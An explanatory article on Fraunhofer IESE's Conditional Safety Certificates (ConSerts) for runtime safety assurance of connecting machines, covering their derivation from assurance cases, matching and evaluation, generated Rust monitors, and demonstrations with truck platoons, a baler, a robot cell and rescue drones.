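# Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts) and runtime safety assurance at Fraunhofer IESE

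## Why systems that connect in the field need conditional certificates

A Conditional Safety Certificate, or ConSert, is a machine-readable set of safety guarantees for a technical system. Each guarantee holds only under stated conditions, which the system itself checks while it operates. Daniel Schneider, Mario Trapp and colleagues developed ConSerts at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), an applied research institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany. They designed ConSerts for machines from different manufacturers that connect to one another after sale, such as cars that coordinate their passage through a crossroads by radio, or a tractor that takes its speed commands from the implement it pulls.

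Researchers call such machines open adaptive systems. They are open because they connect to partners their designers did not know, and adaptive because they reconfigure themselves during operation without an engineer. Both properties conflict with how engineers and authorities approve safety-critical products. In *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, Trapp (2015) traces the conflict to a reasonable principle behind the safety standards: an assessor can certify only what engineers have completely specified and understood.

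### How a product gets its safety approval

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Other industries use similar definitions. Engineers can't determine harm directly from a design, so they start from hazards, or potential sources of harm. For example, it is a hazard if an electric power steering unit turns the wheels without a command. This injures someone only when it happens in a particular situation and mode of operation, such as fast driving in traffic. The standard calls that combination a hazardous event.

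In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, a team rates each hazardous event on three scales: how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could still control the car. The ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must build and verify the function that prevents the event. For cars, this is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from ASIL A to ASIL D. Unwanted steering at motorway speed gets the worst rating on every scale and therefore ASIL D. If the situation were one step rarer, ASIL C would be enough. The resulting safety goal, rated ASIL D, is that the steering must not turn the wheels without a command.

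Engineers then look for everything that could violate the goal. They use fault tree analysis to trace the hazard back to the combinations of causes behind it, and failure modes and effects analysis to trace each component's possible failures to their consequences. For each cause, they define a countermeasure, such as a second sensor or a plausibility check, and record it in a safety concept. Tests and reviews provide evidence that the countermeasures work. An assurance case, also called a safety case, combines the goals, countermeasures and evidence into one structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. An assessor examines the argument and, if it is sound, approves the product for sale.

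That approval covers one configuration. Trapp and Schneider point out in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (2014) that after even a single change, the system must be certified again. In avionics, where verification and certification account for 60 to 70 per cent of development costs, they report that recertifying a small change can cost about as much as the original certification, or more. The unit of approval can also be large. When John Rushby wrote *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and had no procedure for certifying an operating system separately from the aeroplane that used it.

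### Where approval of one configuration breaks down

A car maker buys brakes and steering from suppliers, but it integrates them itself and is responsible for the result. When a farmer couples one company's tractor to another company's implement, there is no such integrator. Each manufacturer has assured its own product, and nobody has carried out a hazard analysis for the two together.

Separate approvals do not close this gap, because parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Rushby gives the example of a jet engine and its thrust reverser, the doors that redirect the exhaust to slow the aircraft after landing. The engine must deliver no more than idle thrust while the doors are unlatched, or it could blow them off. The need for a signal that requests idle thrust comes from the physics of the machine, so an engineer who studied only the data exchanged between the engine and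 reverser controllers would never discover it.

Analysing every combination in advance is also infeasible. Thirty tractor models and two hundred implements make 6,000 pairs, or 150,000 if each machine has five configurations. Satellite receivers and new models add more. Failures multiply the cases further. Rushby notes that *n* components with *m* kinds of degraded behaviour each may give *mⁿ* combinations to consider.

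Manufacturers can respond by approving only fixed pairs of machines, as they did in agriculture. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021), the posted version of a 2015 conference paper, reports that the products then on sale that let an implement control a tractor worked only for specific pairs that the manufacturers had analysed thoroughly beforehand.

The alternative is to admit unknown partners and assume the worst about them. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how this reduces performance, using the example of truck platoons, in which an automated truck follows closely behind another to save fuel. Suppose, for illustration, that both trucks travel at 80 km/h and that the follower can brake at 5 m/s², which brings it to a stop in about 49 metres. A designer who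 knows nothing about the leading truck has to assume it has excellent brakes, say 8 m/s², and can stop in 31 metres. The follower must then keep a gap of at least 18 metres, plus the distance it covers before its own brakes respond. If the leader could guarantee never to brake harder than 6 m/s², the 18 metres would shrink to about 8. The larger gap is just as safe, but the follower loses much of the slipstream and so saves less fuel.

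The standards themselves leave little room for anything more flexible. They require engineers to consider all modes of operation of a system and of every system it works with, which is possible only if those other systems are known. Trapp reads IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, as prohibiting dynamic reconfiguration and the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults, although the standard itself labels both "not recommended" from the second of its four integrity levels upward. He nevertheless accepts the ideas behind the standards as binding, and concludes from them that integration at runtime must be as safe as integration during development, and that a system's changes to itself must be as safe as changes that developers make.

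### Arguing at design time, checking at runtime

IESE divides the safety argument between development and runtime. During development, engineers prepare the hazard analysis, safety concept and assurance case for their own system, much as they always have, and an assessor examines the result. Where the argument depends on facts about a partner or the surroundings that nobody can know yet, the engineers write an explicit condition instead of a pessimistic assumption. In the platoon, the follower's certificate might allow a short gap if the leader guarantees a limit on its braking, and a long gap otherwise. When the trucks meet, their computers only have to check which conditions hold.

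This makes the runtime task far smaller than the design-time one. Cheng, Eder and colleagues observe in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) that many variables that are free during development have definite values during operation, so there are far fewer states to examine. Reich and colleagues similarly note that the system can act on the worst case of its current situation rather than the worst case of all possible situations.

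Modular certificates with guarantees and preconditions already existed for design-time use. They normally contain one fixed set of guarantees and preconditions, which works because the suppliers follow the same integrator's requirements. Trapp argues that two such certificates would hardly ever fit together if they were written independently. A ConSert therefore contains several variants, with stronger guarantees where the partners offer more and weaker ones where they offer less. This flexibility adds work during development, since the assessor must examine every variant.

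Trapp describes further stages that would move more of the work to runtime. Systems would first revise their own safety cases, then repeat tests and safety analyses, and finally perform their own hazard analysis. Each stage allows freer adaptation but leaves less to the judgement of human experts. Trapp expects certification bodies to accept runtime certificates most readily and runtime hazard analysis hardly at all, though he calls this a qualitative estimate because there was no practical experience to test it against. Certificates cover only "known unknowns", where engineers foresaw the type of partner or change and lacked only the particulars, so they give no guarantee for a kind of cooperation that nobody anticipated.

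### Origins, people and projects

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, described the basic idea before IESE did. In 2007 he proposed postponing the parts of certification that can be automated until a system's configuration is known. Each component would publish a model of its behaviour and of what it needs to operate safely, and other components would use the model to check or even construct their interaction with it. He also proposed ranking degraded behaviour by level. If a component has internal faults at level *i* and all its partners deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, it must also deliver a guarantee at level *i* or better. This ranking prevents one failure from causing an unbounded cascade of others, and it resembles the graded guarantees of the later ConSerts.

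A year later, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, tied the proposal to the assurance case, which he wrote as a theorem:

*A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R*

Here *S* is the system, *R* the safety requirement, and *A₁* to *Aₙ* the assumptions under which the system provably meets the requirement. Once engineers have written these assumptions down, software can monitor some of them in operation. Rushby did not want such monitoring to replace assurance before deployment, and he gave an example of its limits. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched and climbed erratically after a unit that supplies its motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software relied on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. Rushby writes that monitoring this assumption would not have been feasible, because faulty components are often hard to detect. The same difficulty applies to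 ConSerts, whose conditions protect only as far as a machine can observe them reliably.

Schneider and Trapp of IESE noted in *Runtime Safety Models in Open Systems of Systems* (2009) that researchers had several methods for connecting components dynamically but had done little work on the safety of the resulting systems. They sketched the certificates in a four-page workshop paper, *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010), under the keyword "plug&safe". Schneider and Trapp (2011) then showed how to specify the certificates, convert them into machine-readable form, and evaluate them. A journal article, *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013), followed. Schneider's doctoral thesis at Kaiserslautern, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), presented the complete framework, including the evaluation protocols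 and guidance on the engineering behind a certificate. In validating the approach, Schneider found it feasible but also identified limitations.

In 2015 the IESE group joined researchers from the University of Hull, Siemens and the Austrian engineering company AVL to propose the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). A DDI is a model that contains a component's safety requirements, the arguments that the component meets them, and the supporting analyses. The manufacturer creates the DDI during design, issues it with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life. Schneider and colleagues planned a common data format so that companies along a supply chain could exchange DDIs even if they use different tools. They described ConSerts as an "embryonic" form of the DDI, limited to safety and to the moment when systems connect.

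The European Union funded the work that followed. In the DEIS project, IESE, Hull, AVL, the University of York and others built the exchange format and the engineering methods around it. Jan Reich and colleagues used the results to derive ConSerts from design-time safety models, which they say earlier research had barely examined. A successor project, SESAME, applied executable DDIs to teams of robots. Schneider and Reich have continued the work at IESE. Trapp moved to Munich, where he became head of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and a professor at the Technical University. On its *ConSerts* page, IESE now offers the method to industry with software libraries and protocols, and also recommends using it at design time for products with many variants.

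### Dynamic safety cases and backup controllers

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ibrahim Habli and Ganesh Pai proposed dynamic safety cases, in which data from operation are added to the safety case and engineers or software revise the argument when the evidence no longer supports it. *Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems* (Cârlan, 2017) explores a related idea for systems that connect at runtime. With a ConSert, the argument doesn't change after the assessor approves it, and the machine only selects among variants the assessor has already examined. This is less flexible than revising the argument, but it doesn't require a machine to judge whether a new argument is sound.

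Another approach, which Rushby associates with the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly. A monitor watches the complex controller and switches to the simple one when behaviour approaches a safety limit, so the engineers don't have to prove the complex controller correct. This protects a single system from its own software, but it gives a partner system no information about what it can rely on, which a ConSert is meant to provide. Trapp's framework allows a manufacturer to combine the two by protecting a component with a monitor and describing the resulting guarantee in a certificate.

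Any such arrangement depends on the monitor being right. In 1997, the crew of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a violent upset when the display system registered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The reading was correct, but the software treated it as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the instruments when the pilots most needed them. A ConSert is open to the same kind of error, since a false alarm from one of its runtime checks can withdraw a guarantee that the partner system is relying on.

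## How a ConSert is derived, matched and evaluated

The machine-evaluated part of a ConSert is a set of Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and return a true-or-false result. Schneider and colleagues define each function as a tuple (*D*, *R*, *BG*, *E*, *g*). The output *g* is a guarantee. The inputs are the demands *D*, which partner systems must meet, and the runtime evidence *R*, which comes from checks during operation. *BG* is a set of AND and OR gates, and *E* is the set of connections from the inputs through the gates to the guarantee.

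Reich and colleagues wrote such functions for a platoon of two trucks, in which a person drives the leader and software controls the follower's speed and braking. The follower can guarantee a safe distance at high quality, meaning with a short gap, if three conditions hold. The communication delay must be under 300 milliseconds (*r₁*), the follower's measurement of its own speed must be healthy (*r₂*), and the leader must guarantee that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high (*d₁*). A medium-quality guarantee, with a longer gap, tolerates an error of 4 km/h (*d₂*). With ∧ standing for AND, the two functions are:

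*g₁ = r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ d₁*

*g₂ = r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ d₂*

Engineers rank the guarantees from 1, the best, to *n*, the worst. Several can be true at once (for example, an error within 2 km/h is also within 4 km/h), and the system then uses the best-ranked one. The lowest-ranked guarantee is a default that holds under any conditions. For the trucks, the default is no platooning. For a baler that controls the tractor pulling it, Schneider and colleagues propose very restricted operation, such as operation without automated steering.

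A ConSert's logic has no NOT gate, so losing an input can remove a guarantee but never create one. The code in Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to the institute's online handbook on ConSerts, also treats an unknown value as false. When a sensor stops reporting, the system therefore loses performance but not safety, provided that it can safely switch to a lower-performance mode.

For each guarantee, engineers specify a possible failure, a bound on it, the situations in which the bound applies, and an integrity level. One of the baler's guarantees is that the tractor will not start moving by itself from standstill, with integrity level AgPL d on the agricultural scale. Schneider and colleagues chose this level because they assumed that bystanders are often nearby, as they would be close to houses. AgPL c would be enough on remote fields. They therefore add a medium guarantee that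 allows full automation only in suitable areas, which the machine could recognise from its satellite position and a map. They note that this positioning would also have to be safe.

### Deriving the conditions from the assurance case

IESE derives the conditions with established safety methods, as it first described in *Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013). For the platoon, Reich and colleagues began by defining a safe gap. They used a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017. The follower must be able to stop in time even if the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still accelerating:

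*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c*

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *ρ* its reaction time, *a* its maximum acceleration during that time, and *b* the lower bound on the braking it can achieve. The leader's speed is *u* and its maximum braking is *c*. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before its brakes respond, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

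The hazard is a gap shorter than *d*. The team rated it ASIL D in the worst case and set the safety goal that the trucks must not violate the safe distance while platooning. A gap exists only between two trucks, so the goal applies to the platoon as a whole. The engineers then divide the work of meeting it between the leader and follower roles, without knowing which truck models will fill them.

Next, the engineers analyse what could violate the goal. The follower's computer could underestimate part of its own stopping distance or overestimate the leader's braking distance, or the actual gap could be smaller than the computed one. For each quantity in the formula, the engineers can assume a worst-case value or measure the actual value in operation. A worst-case value needs a justification; for instance, physics might support the assumption that the leader never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s².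 A measurement needs a monitor with the same integrity as the safety goal, here ASIL D. Reich and colleagues chose to monitor both trucks' speeds and the communication delay, and to use worst-case values for acceleration and braking.

The team made the follower responsible for the platoon's safety because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state if the radio link fails. They did not want to rely on the leader's driver. The leader provides its speed, which its own sensors measure much better than the follower could from behind. The team had found in past projects that it helps to have few such services and demands, since companies have to agree on each one.

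Each truck then needs its own assurance case. The follower's argument stops wherever it depends on a service from another system, and the other system's argument starts there. IESE converts the elements of the argument as follows:

| Assurance case | ConSert | Example from the follower truck |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level goal | Guarantee | Safe distance at high quality |
| Evidence that depends on another system | Demand | Leader's speed error of at most 2 km/h |
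| Other evidence available only in operation | Runtime evidence | Communication delay under 300 ms |
| Argument over all points, or over at least one | AND gate, or OR gate | All three conditions must hold |

A ConSert omits test results and other evidence that engineers complete before sale, so it is much smaller than the argument behind it. Runtime evidence can come from sensors, but IESE also includes manual checks, such as a safety engineer's approval of an installation.

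### Matching certificates when systems connect

Software compares each demand with the other systems' guarantees when the systems connect, a stage IESE calls composition time. To match, a guarantee and a demand must belong to the same type of service and concern the same property. If the property is a number, the guaranteed range must also lie within the range the demand accepts. For example, a guaranteed speed error of at most 2 km/h meets the demand of the follower's medium level, which accepts an error of up to 4 km/h. A guarantee of at most 4 km/h doesn't meet a demand for at most 2 km/h, because the error could be 3 km/h.

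For some properties, the rule is reversed. Suppose a vehicle needs a partner's sensor to detect obstacles at any distance from 0 to 100 metres. A sensor that covers 0 to 150 metres is sufficient, although its range is larger than demanded. Engineers must therefore record for each property whether the demand means "at most" or "at least". If they choose the wrong one, the software will accept unsuitable partners and reject suitable ones.

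The software adds systems one at a time, starting with those that have no demands. It rejects a system if any of its demands lacks a matching guarantee. The order matters, and IESE's tool leaves it to the user. The connections must not form a loop, so two trucks cannot each base a guarantee on the other's. This prevents circular arguments, but it also forces designers to give every cooperation a hierarchy, even one between equals.

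A successful match shows only that the systems can cooperate safely in principle. When they connect, the leader may have a faulty sensor or the radio link may be slow.

### Evaluating guarantees during operation

Once the systems are working together, at what IESE calls evaluation time, they keep checking their runtime evidence and exchanging the results. The evaluation starts with systems that have no demands and moves up to the system responsible for the cooperation. In the platoon, it starts with the leader, which gets its speed from the wheel-speed sensors of its stability control and from an estimate based on engine speed. The leader guarantees an error of at most 2 km/h when both sources work, and at most 4 km/h when only the engine-based estimate does. The follower combines this guarantee with its own evidence and selects the best level that holds.

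The safe distance grows with the possible error in the leader's reported speed. Suppose, for illustration, that both trucks report 80 km/h. The follower has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 54.3 metres to stop. The leader can brake at 8 m/s². If the leader's reported speed may be 2 km/h too high, the leader could be travelling at 78 km/h and stop in 29.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 24.9 metres. If the error may be 4 km/h, the leader could be travelling at 76 km/h and stop in 27.9 metres, so the safe distance is about 26.4 metres.

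When the wheel-speed source fails, the leader withdraws its stronger guarantee. In the follower, *g₁* becomes false while *g₂* remains true, and the required gap grows by 1.5 metres. The platoon continues with a little more air drag. If the engine-based estimate also fails, or the communication delay reaches 300 milliseconds, neither guarantee holds and the trucks must stop platooning.

In this example, most of the extra distance comes from quantities that the ConSert doesn't cover. If the engineers assumed that the leader could brake at 9.81 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance with the smaller speed error would be 30.3 metres, or 5.4 metres more. A guarantee about the leader's braking would therefore help more than a better speed guarantee, but it would be harder to give, since a truck's braking depends on its load and the road surface.

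A single false reading should not make the follower drop back. The monitor in Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time* therefore stores the latest samples of each piece of evidence and uses the majority value. With three samples, as in IESE's benchmark, a real sensor failure changes the result only at the second bad sample, which delays the response by one sampling period. At ten samples per second, this is 0.1 seconds, in which a truck at 80 km/h travels 2.2 metres. A monitor also collects its partners' guarantees as evidence, so if each system filters what it receives, the delays add up along the hierarchy. Using more samples would suppress more false alarms but increase the delay.

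During this delay, the follower relies on a guarantee that may no longer be true. It then needs about 1.7 seconds to widen the gap by 1.5 metres if it slows at 1 m/s² relative to the leader. The Boolean functions only determine which level applies, so the engineers must show separately that changing levels is safe, for example by adding a margin to the gap.

### Why certified parts may still be unsafe together

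Trapp and Schneider acknowledge that matching certificates do not solve the problem of Rushby's jet engine and thrust reverser, which is that a combination can be unsafe even when its parts meet all of one another's demands.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) respond that one system should organise the cooperation, so that it does not come about by chance. This system should also direct the others and take responsibility for the safety of the whole while the cooperation lasts. Its manufacturer analyses the hazards of the entire cooperation and turns the results into demands on the partners. In the platoon, the follower's manufacturer does this. For the baler, the IESE researchers assume that the agricultural manufacturers have agreed to give this responsibility to the maker of the controlling application.

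Runtime evidence covers properties that no partner can guarantee alone, such as independence. Two speed readings protect against each other's errors only if they come from different sensors, and two suppliers may be unable to tell whether they do until their products connect. These checks need information from several systems, so manufacturers have to agree on how to perform them.

With these additions, a ConSert no longer relies on the assumption that a system is safe if its parts are safe, because someone has analysed the whole system in terms of roles rather than particular products. An engineer who analysed the engine and reverser in this way could discover the need for idle thrust and make it a demand. This approach is less complete when cooperations overlap. Schneider and colleagues expect vehicles to form several temporary hierarchies at the same time, for example for platooning and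 overtaking. Each hierarchy has a responsible system, but a hazard could arise from the combination of two hierarchies, and neither system would be responsible for it.

### Limits of the certificates

Engineers can prepare only for variants they foresee, and even these can become too numerous. They can reduce the number by defining only a few guarantees, but then the system will sometimes perform worse than it safely could. Trapp and Schneider suggest that a system with too many variants should carry its safety case as well as its certificate, so that it can work out guarantees nobody listed in advance.

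Manufacturers also need a shared vocabulary. If one company defines speed error as the largest momentary error and another as the average error over a second, their certificates may match even though they mean different things. IESE wants standards organisations to define the terms for each industry, perhaps by extending existing data dictionaries. In 2024, after more than ten years of work on ConSerts, Schneider and colleagues still described the lack of common formats and protocols as a significant obstacle. IESE cannot remove it with better software, because competing companies have to agree on the definitions.

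Yes-or-no logic discards information. A delay of 299 milliseconds satisfies the follower's condition and one of 301 does not, although the danger is nearly the same. The logic also ignores small doubts. If ten independent checks are each 99 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 90 per cent, yet an AND gate returns true. Engineers have to account for these errors when they set the bounds and integrity levels. The IESE researchers accept the criticism, and in 2024 they suggested investigating logic that can calculate with probabilities and degrees of truth. Müller's *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems* (2019) develops a related type of contract that also uses quantitative evidence, again with platooning as the main example. Yes-or-no logic still has the practical advantage that an assessor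 can read it, and Schneider and colleagues argue that engineers can build it to a high integrity level with ordinary methods.

Runtime checks cannot make up for a hazard that the original analysis missed. The platoon's safety concept explicitly requires the engineers to have identified all relevant failure modes, and the evidence that they have is their own fault analysis. If they overlooked one, every condition in the ConSert could be true while the trucks were in danger. Conventional certificates have the same weakness, but a ConSert applies the analysis to partners that the engineers have never seen.

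A ConSert also depends on partners sending correct information. An independent assessor can check the leader's certificate before sale, but the follower later receives only a message that a guarantee holds. A defective monitor could make that message wrong, or an attacker could forge it. In 2015, Schneider and colleagues named the interplay of safety and security as a focus of their further work, and Cheng and colleagues found only initial ideas for extending ConSerts to security. Engineers can add their own error detection rather than rely fully on a partner. For example, the follower could compare the leader's reported speed with a radar measurement. This would expose a large error, but the follower measures the leader's speed less accurately than the leader does, so it could not reliably confirm a bound of 2 km/h.

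## What the demonstrations and measurements show

The practical evidence ranges from a worked design for farm machinery to software for a robot cell to tests with search-and-rescue drones. The people who built each system also evaluated it.

### A baler that drives its tractor

Schneider and colleagues took the example for their 2015 paper from agriculture, where machines from different manufacturers already control one another. With a function called Tractor Implement Management, an implement can set the tractor's speed and steering angle and operate its power take-off, the rotating shaft that drives the implement. In the example, a round baler guides the tractor along the swath, the row of cut crop. A scanner on the front of the tractor measures where the swath lies and how much crop it contains. When the bale reaches a preset size, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. The operator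 then restarts the process.

While the tractor stands still, it could accelerate by itself or its power take-off could start. Under ISO 25119, the agricultural safety standard, the researchers rated unwanted acceleration from standstill as life-threatening and uncontrollable, so the required agricultural performance level (AgPL) depends on how often people are nearby. AgPL d applies if people are nearby for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time (6 to 60 minutes in a ten-hour day), and the lower AgPL c applies at 0.1 to 1 per cent (36 seconds to 6 minutes).

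The strongest of the ConSert's three guarantees combines AgPL b for the baling service as a whole with AgPL d for acceleration from standstill. The manufacturer therefore has to meet the more expensive AgPL d only for the properties that need it.

This example shows that engineers can express the results of an ordinary agricultural hazard analysis as a ConSert. Schneider and colleagues did not build or measure the system, however. They also assumed the safe positioning that the medium guarantee needs, although an error in the map could let a machine with the lower integrity level work next to a playground.

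### A robot cell and its laser scanner

Fraunhofer IESE worked out a second example in more detail, using a robot cell from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A robot arm picks material out of boxes on a workbench, and a worker brings and collects the boxes. Because the worker has to reach the bench, a fence cannot enclose the robot completely. Factories that make individual products often rearrange such cells, so an approval for one layout would soon be out of date.

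In its hazard table, IESE rates a collision with the arm at a risk index of 4 before protective measures and 1 afterwards. The main measure is to slow the arm in steps as a person approaches and stop it if the person comes too close. This control function needs Performance Level d, the second-highest of five levels for machinery. IESE describes the assessment as an example and warns readers not to consider it complete or correct.

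The arm can work safely only if it can stop before a person reaches it. Its stopping time depends on its speed, load, position and electronic delay. For each speed setting, the arm's ConSert therefore contains a demand that the surroundings stay free of people for at least the stopping time. A laser scanner monitoring the floor around the cell provides the corresponding guarantee.

To derive this guarantee, Fraunhofer IESE first calculates the smallest useful zone for the scanner, following ISO 13855, a standard on how far protective devices must be from a hazard:

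*t₀ = (tₛ + tᵢ) n + tₚ*

*S₀ = 1600 t₀ + T + Z + C*

The scanner's response time *t₀* is the time for one scan *tₛ* plus an allowance for interference *tᵢ*, multiplied by the number of scans *n* that the scanner evaluates before it responds, plus the processing time *tₚ*. The standard assumes that a person walks at 1,600 mm per second. The minimum zone *S₀* is the distance the person covers during the response time, plus allowances for measurement tolerance (*T*), reflections (*Z*) and a reaching arm that the scanner doesn't detect (*C*). *C* is 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the scanner's mounting height.

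Suppose a scan takes 30 milliseconds and the scanner evaluates two scans. If processing takes another 35 milliseconds and there is no interference allowance, the response time is 95 milliseconds, and a person walks 152 mm in that time. With the scanner mounted at 300 mm, the allowance for reaching is 1,080 mm. If tolerance and reflections add 100 mm, the minimum zone is 1,332 mm.

In a zone of 1,332 mm, the scanner's own response uses all the available time and leaves the robot none to stop. Each additional 1,600 mm provides one second, so extending the zone by 800 mm, to 2,132 mm, supports a guarantee of 0.5 seconds. The workspace's ConSert subtracts network delays and allowances for the layout before it passes the guarantee on to the robot. It also requires a health and safety engineer to approve the installation. If 0.45 seconds remain, an arm that needs 0.4 seconds to stop from full speed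 may run at full speed, but one that needs 0.6 seconds must run more slowly.

This result depends heavily on the scanner's settings. Evaluating 16 scans instead of two would make false alarms less likely, but would raise the response time to 515 milliseconds and the minimum zone to 2,004 mm. The same 2,132 mm zone would then support a guarantee of only 0.08 seconds. Engineers would also have to subtract the delay caused by the majority filter in the ConSert monitor.

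### Generating the monitor code

*Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) introduced a way to generate the monitors automatically and showed that it was feasible on a robot-assisted manufacturing case. Hillen, Huck and Laxman then described the whole process from design to operation, again for people and robots working together. IESE's tool, conserts-rs, reads ConSerts that engineers have modelled in separate software, can check whether they fit together, and translates each one into a monitor in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors.

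The generated code includes physical units, so the compiler rejects a program that supplies a distance where the monitor expects a speed. Engineers generate the monitor during development, so any revision of the ConSert requires new software on the machine.

One of the generated functions in Fraunhofer IESE's example guarantees that the area far from the robot is free of people. It returns true if a health and safety engineer has approved the installation and either the far zone is empty or the detected object approaches at no more than 2 metres per second. That limit is higher than the 1.6 metres per second in the scanner calculation, so a person could cross 800 mm in 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5. The code is only an illustration, but a code generator would reproduce such a mismatch, and a human reviewer would have to find it.

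Fraunhofer IESE also measured how much computing the monitors need. The test board had a 64 MHz processor, 1 MB of flash memory and 256 kB of working memory. Manufacturers don't use this board in safety-critical products, but IESE considers its speed and memory comparable to those of the chips they do use. The team varied how many pieces of runtime evidence the program checked and recorded the program's size and the processor cycles it needed. They set every piece of evidence to false and joined the pieces with an OR gate, so the processor had to check every input. After each evaluation cycle, the test program reset all its inputs to "unknown" so that it could not treat an old reading as a new one.

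Such simple logic is unlikely to be too slow. At ten evaluations per second, the processor has 6.4 million cycles for each one, so a monitor would have to use 64,000 cycles per evaluation to occupy 1 per cent of the processor. The benchmark timed only the filtering and the logic, not reading the sensors, sending messages between machines or stopping the robot, which are likely to take much longer.

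IESE also published an example program for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. The program gives the monitor a constant speed of 5 metres per second instead of a sensor reading, so it shows how to connect the software but not how the monitor behaves when a person walks into the cell. IESE notes that this version of ROS is unsuitable for safety-critical use.

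### Checking that the code matches the certificate

A correct ConSert does not ensure safety if the monitor generated from it contains an error. Fraunhofer IESE's *Verification and Validation* divides the problem into three questions: whether the ConSert describes the right conditions, whether the tool translates them correctly into Rust, and whether the compiler turns the Rust code into a correct program.

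Safety engineers have to judge the conditions. To check the translation into code, IESE relies on tests and code review. The generated monitor has about 150 lines of fixed code plus about 10 for each element of the ConSert, so a ConSert with 20 elements produces about 350 lines, which one person can review. Many of the Boolean functions are also small enough to test completely. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations and twenty have about a million, which a computer can test quickly.

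The compiler was the weak point because IESE had no way to validate the compilation step when it wrote the handbook, in about 2022. IESE hoped to use Ferrocene, a project to create a verified Rust compiler, and also wanted to verify the software libraries that the monitor uses.

Research on other monitoring languages has gone further. In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) built a compiler that also generates Rust monitors, but adds annotations that a separate tool can use to prove the code correct. The proof establishes that the monitor's results are correct, that it has no memory faults and that each computation ends. For every specification they tried, the method either produced a proof or exposed an error in the specification.

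*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Copilot, a framework that generates monitors in the programming language C. The tool proves that a monitor and its compiled form give equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs, and that compilation adds no new way to crash. ConSerts use simpler logic than either language, so similar proofs should be possible for them. Such a proof would remove doubts about the translation, but it would not reveal an error in the ConSert itself, such as a wrong speed limit.

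### Search-and-rescue drones

The SESAME project tested ConSerts in a larger system. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, used three commercial drones that search an area together and detect people with their cameras. ConSerts combine the results of several monitoring techniques at four levels:

| Level | What the ConSerts evaluate | Possible results |
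|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Satellite signal and signs of attack; camera health and image quality; radio links to nearby drones | Which ways of finding the position are usable |
| Navigation | The usable ways of finding the position | Accuracy within 0.5, 0.75 or 1 metre, or a default |
| Drone | Navigation accuracy; reliability of propulsion, communication and energy supply | Continue and accept extra tasks; continue; hold position; return or land; emergency landing |
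| Mission | The results from all drones | Complete as planned; redistribute tasks; mission cannot be completed in full |

With this structure, the mission can continue despite a local problem. If one drone has to land, for example, the mission level can reassign that drone's remaining area to another that has reported spare capacity.

The drones also show that a system may be unable to keep even its weakest guarantee, the default, which is supposed to hold under any conditions. Trucks can stop platooning and a baler can stop steering the tractor, but a drone's default is a controlled emergency landing, which requires enough power and working rotors.

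In the battery test, one drone's battery overheated and its charge fell from 80 to 40 per cent after 250 seconds. The mission was due to end after about 510 seconds. In the comparison case, without SESAME's techniques, the drone returned to base at once for a new battery, and the team estimated that the replacement would take 60 seconds. With the techniques, the drone continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9 at about 510 seconds, when the mission was already complete. Nikolaou and colleagues report an availability of about 91 per cent with the techniques and 80 per cent without them.

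The drone gained availability by taking more risk than the one that turned back immediately, although Nikolaou and colleagues present this result as an improvement in safety. If the 0.9 is the probability of having already failed, as is usual in reliability analysis, nine out of ten drones in the same condition would have failed before the mission ended. The baseline is also easy to beat, since a simple rule such as returning at 25 per cent charge might have let the drone finish too. Nikolaou and colleagues do not define availability, and losing 60 seconds of a 570-second mission would give 89 per cent, not 80.

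The accuracy result is equally hard to interpret. At a higher altitude, the estimated uncertainty of the person detection exceeded the limit of 90 per cent, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75 per cent, and the team reports an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. They give no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also do not report how many people the system missed, which matters in a search because most images contain nobody. If people appeared in only 2 of 1,000 images, a detector that never found anyone would also be 99.8 per cent accurate. Flying lower also makes the search take longer, because the camera sees a smaller area.

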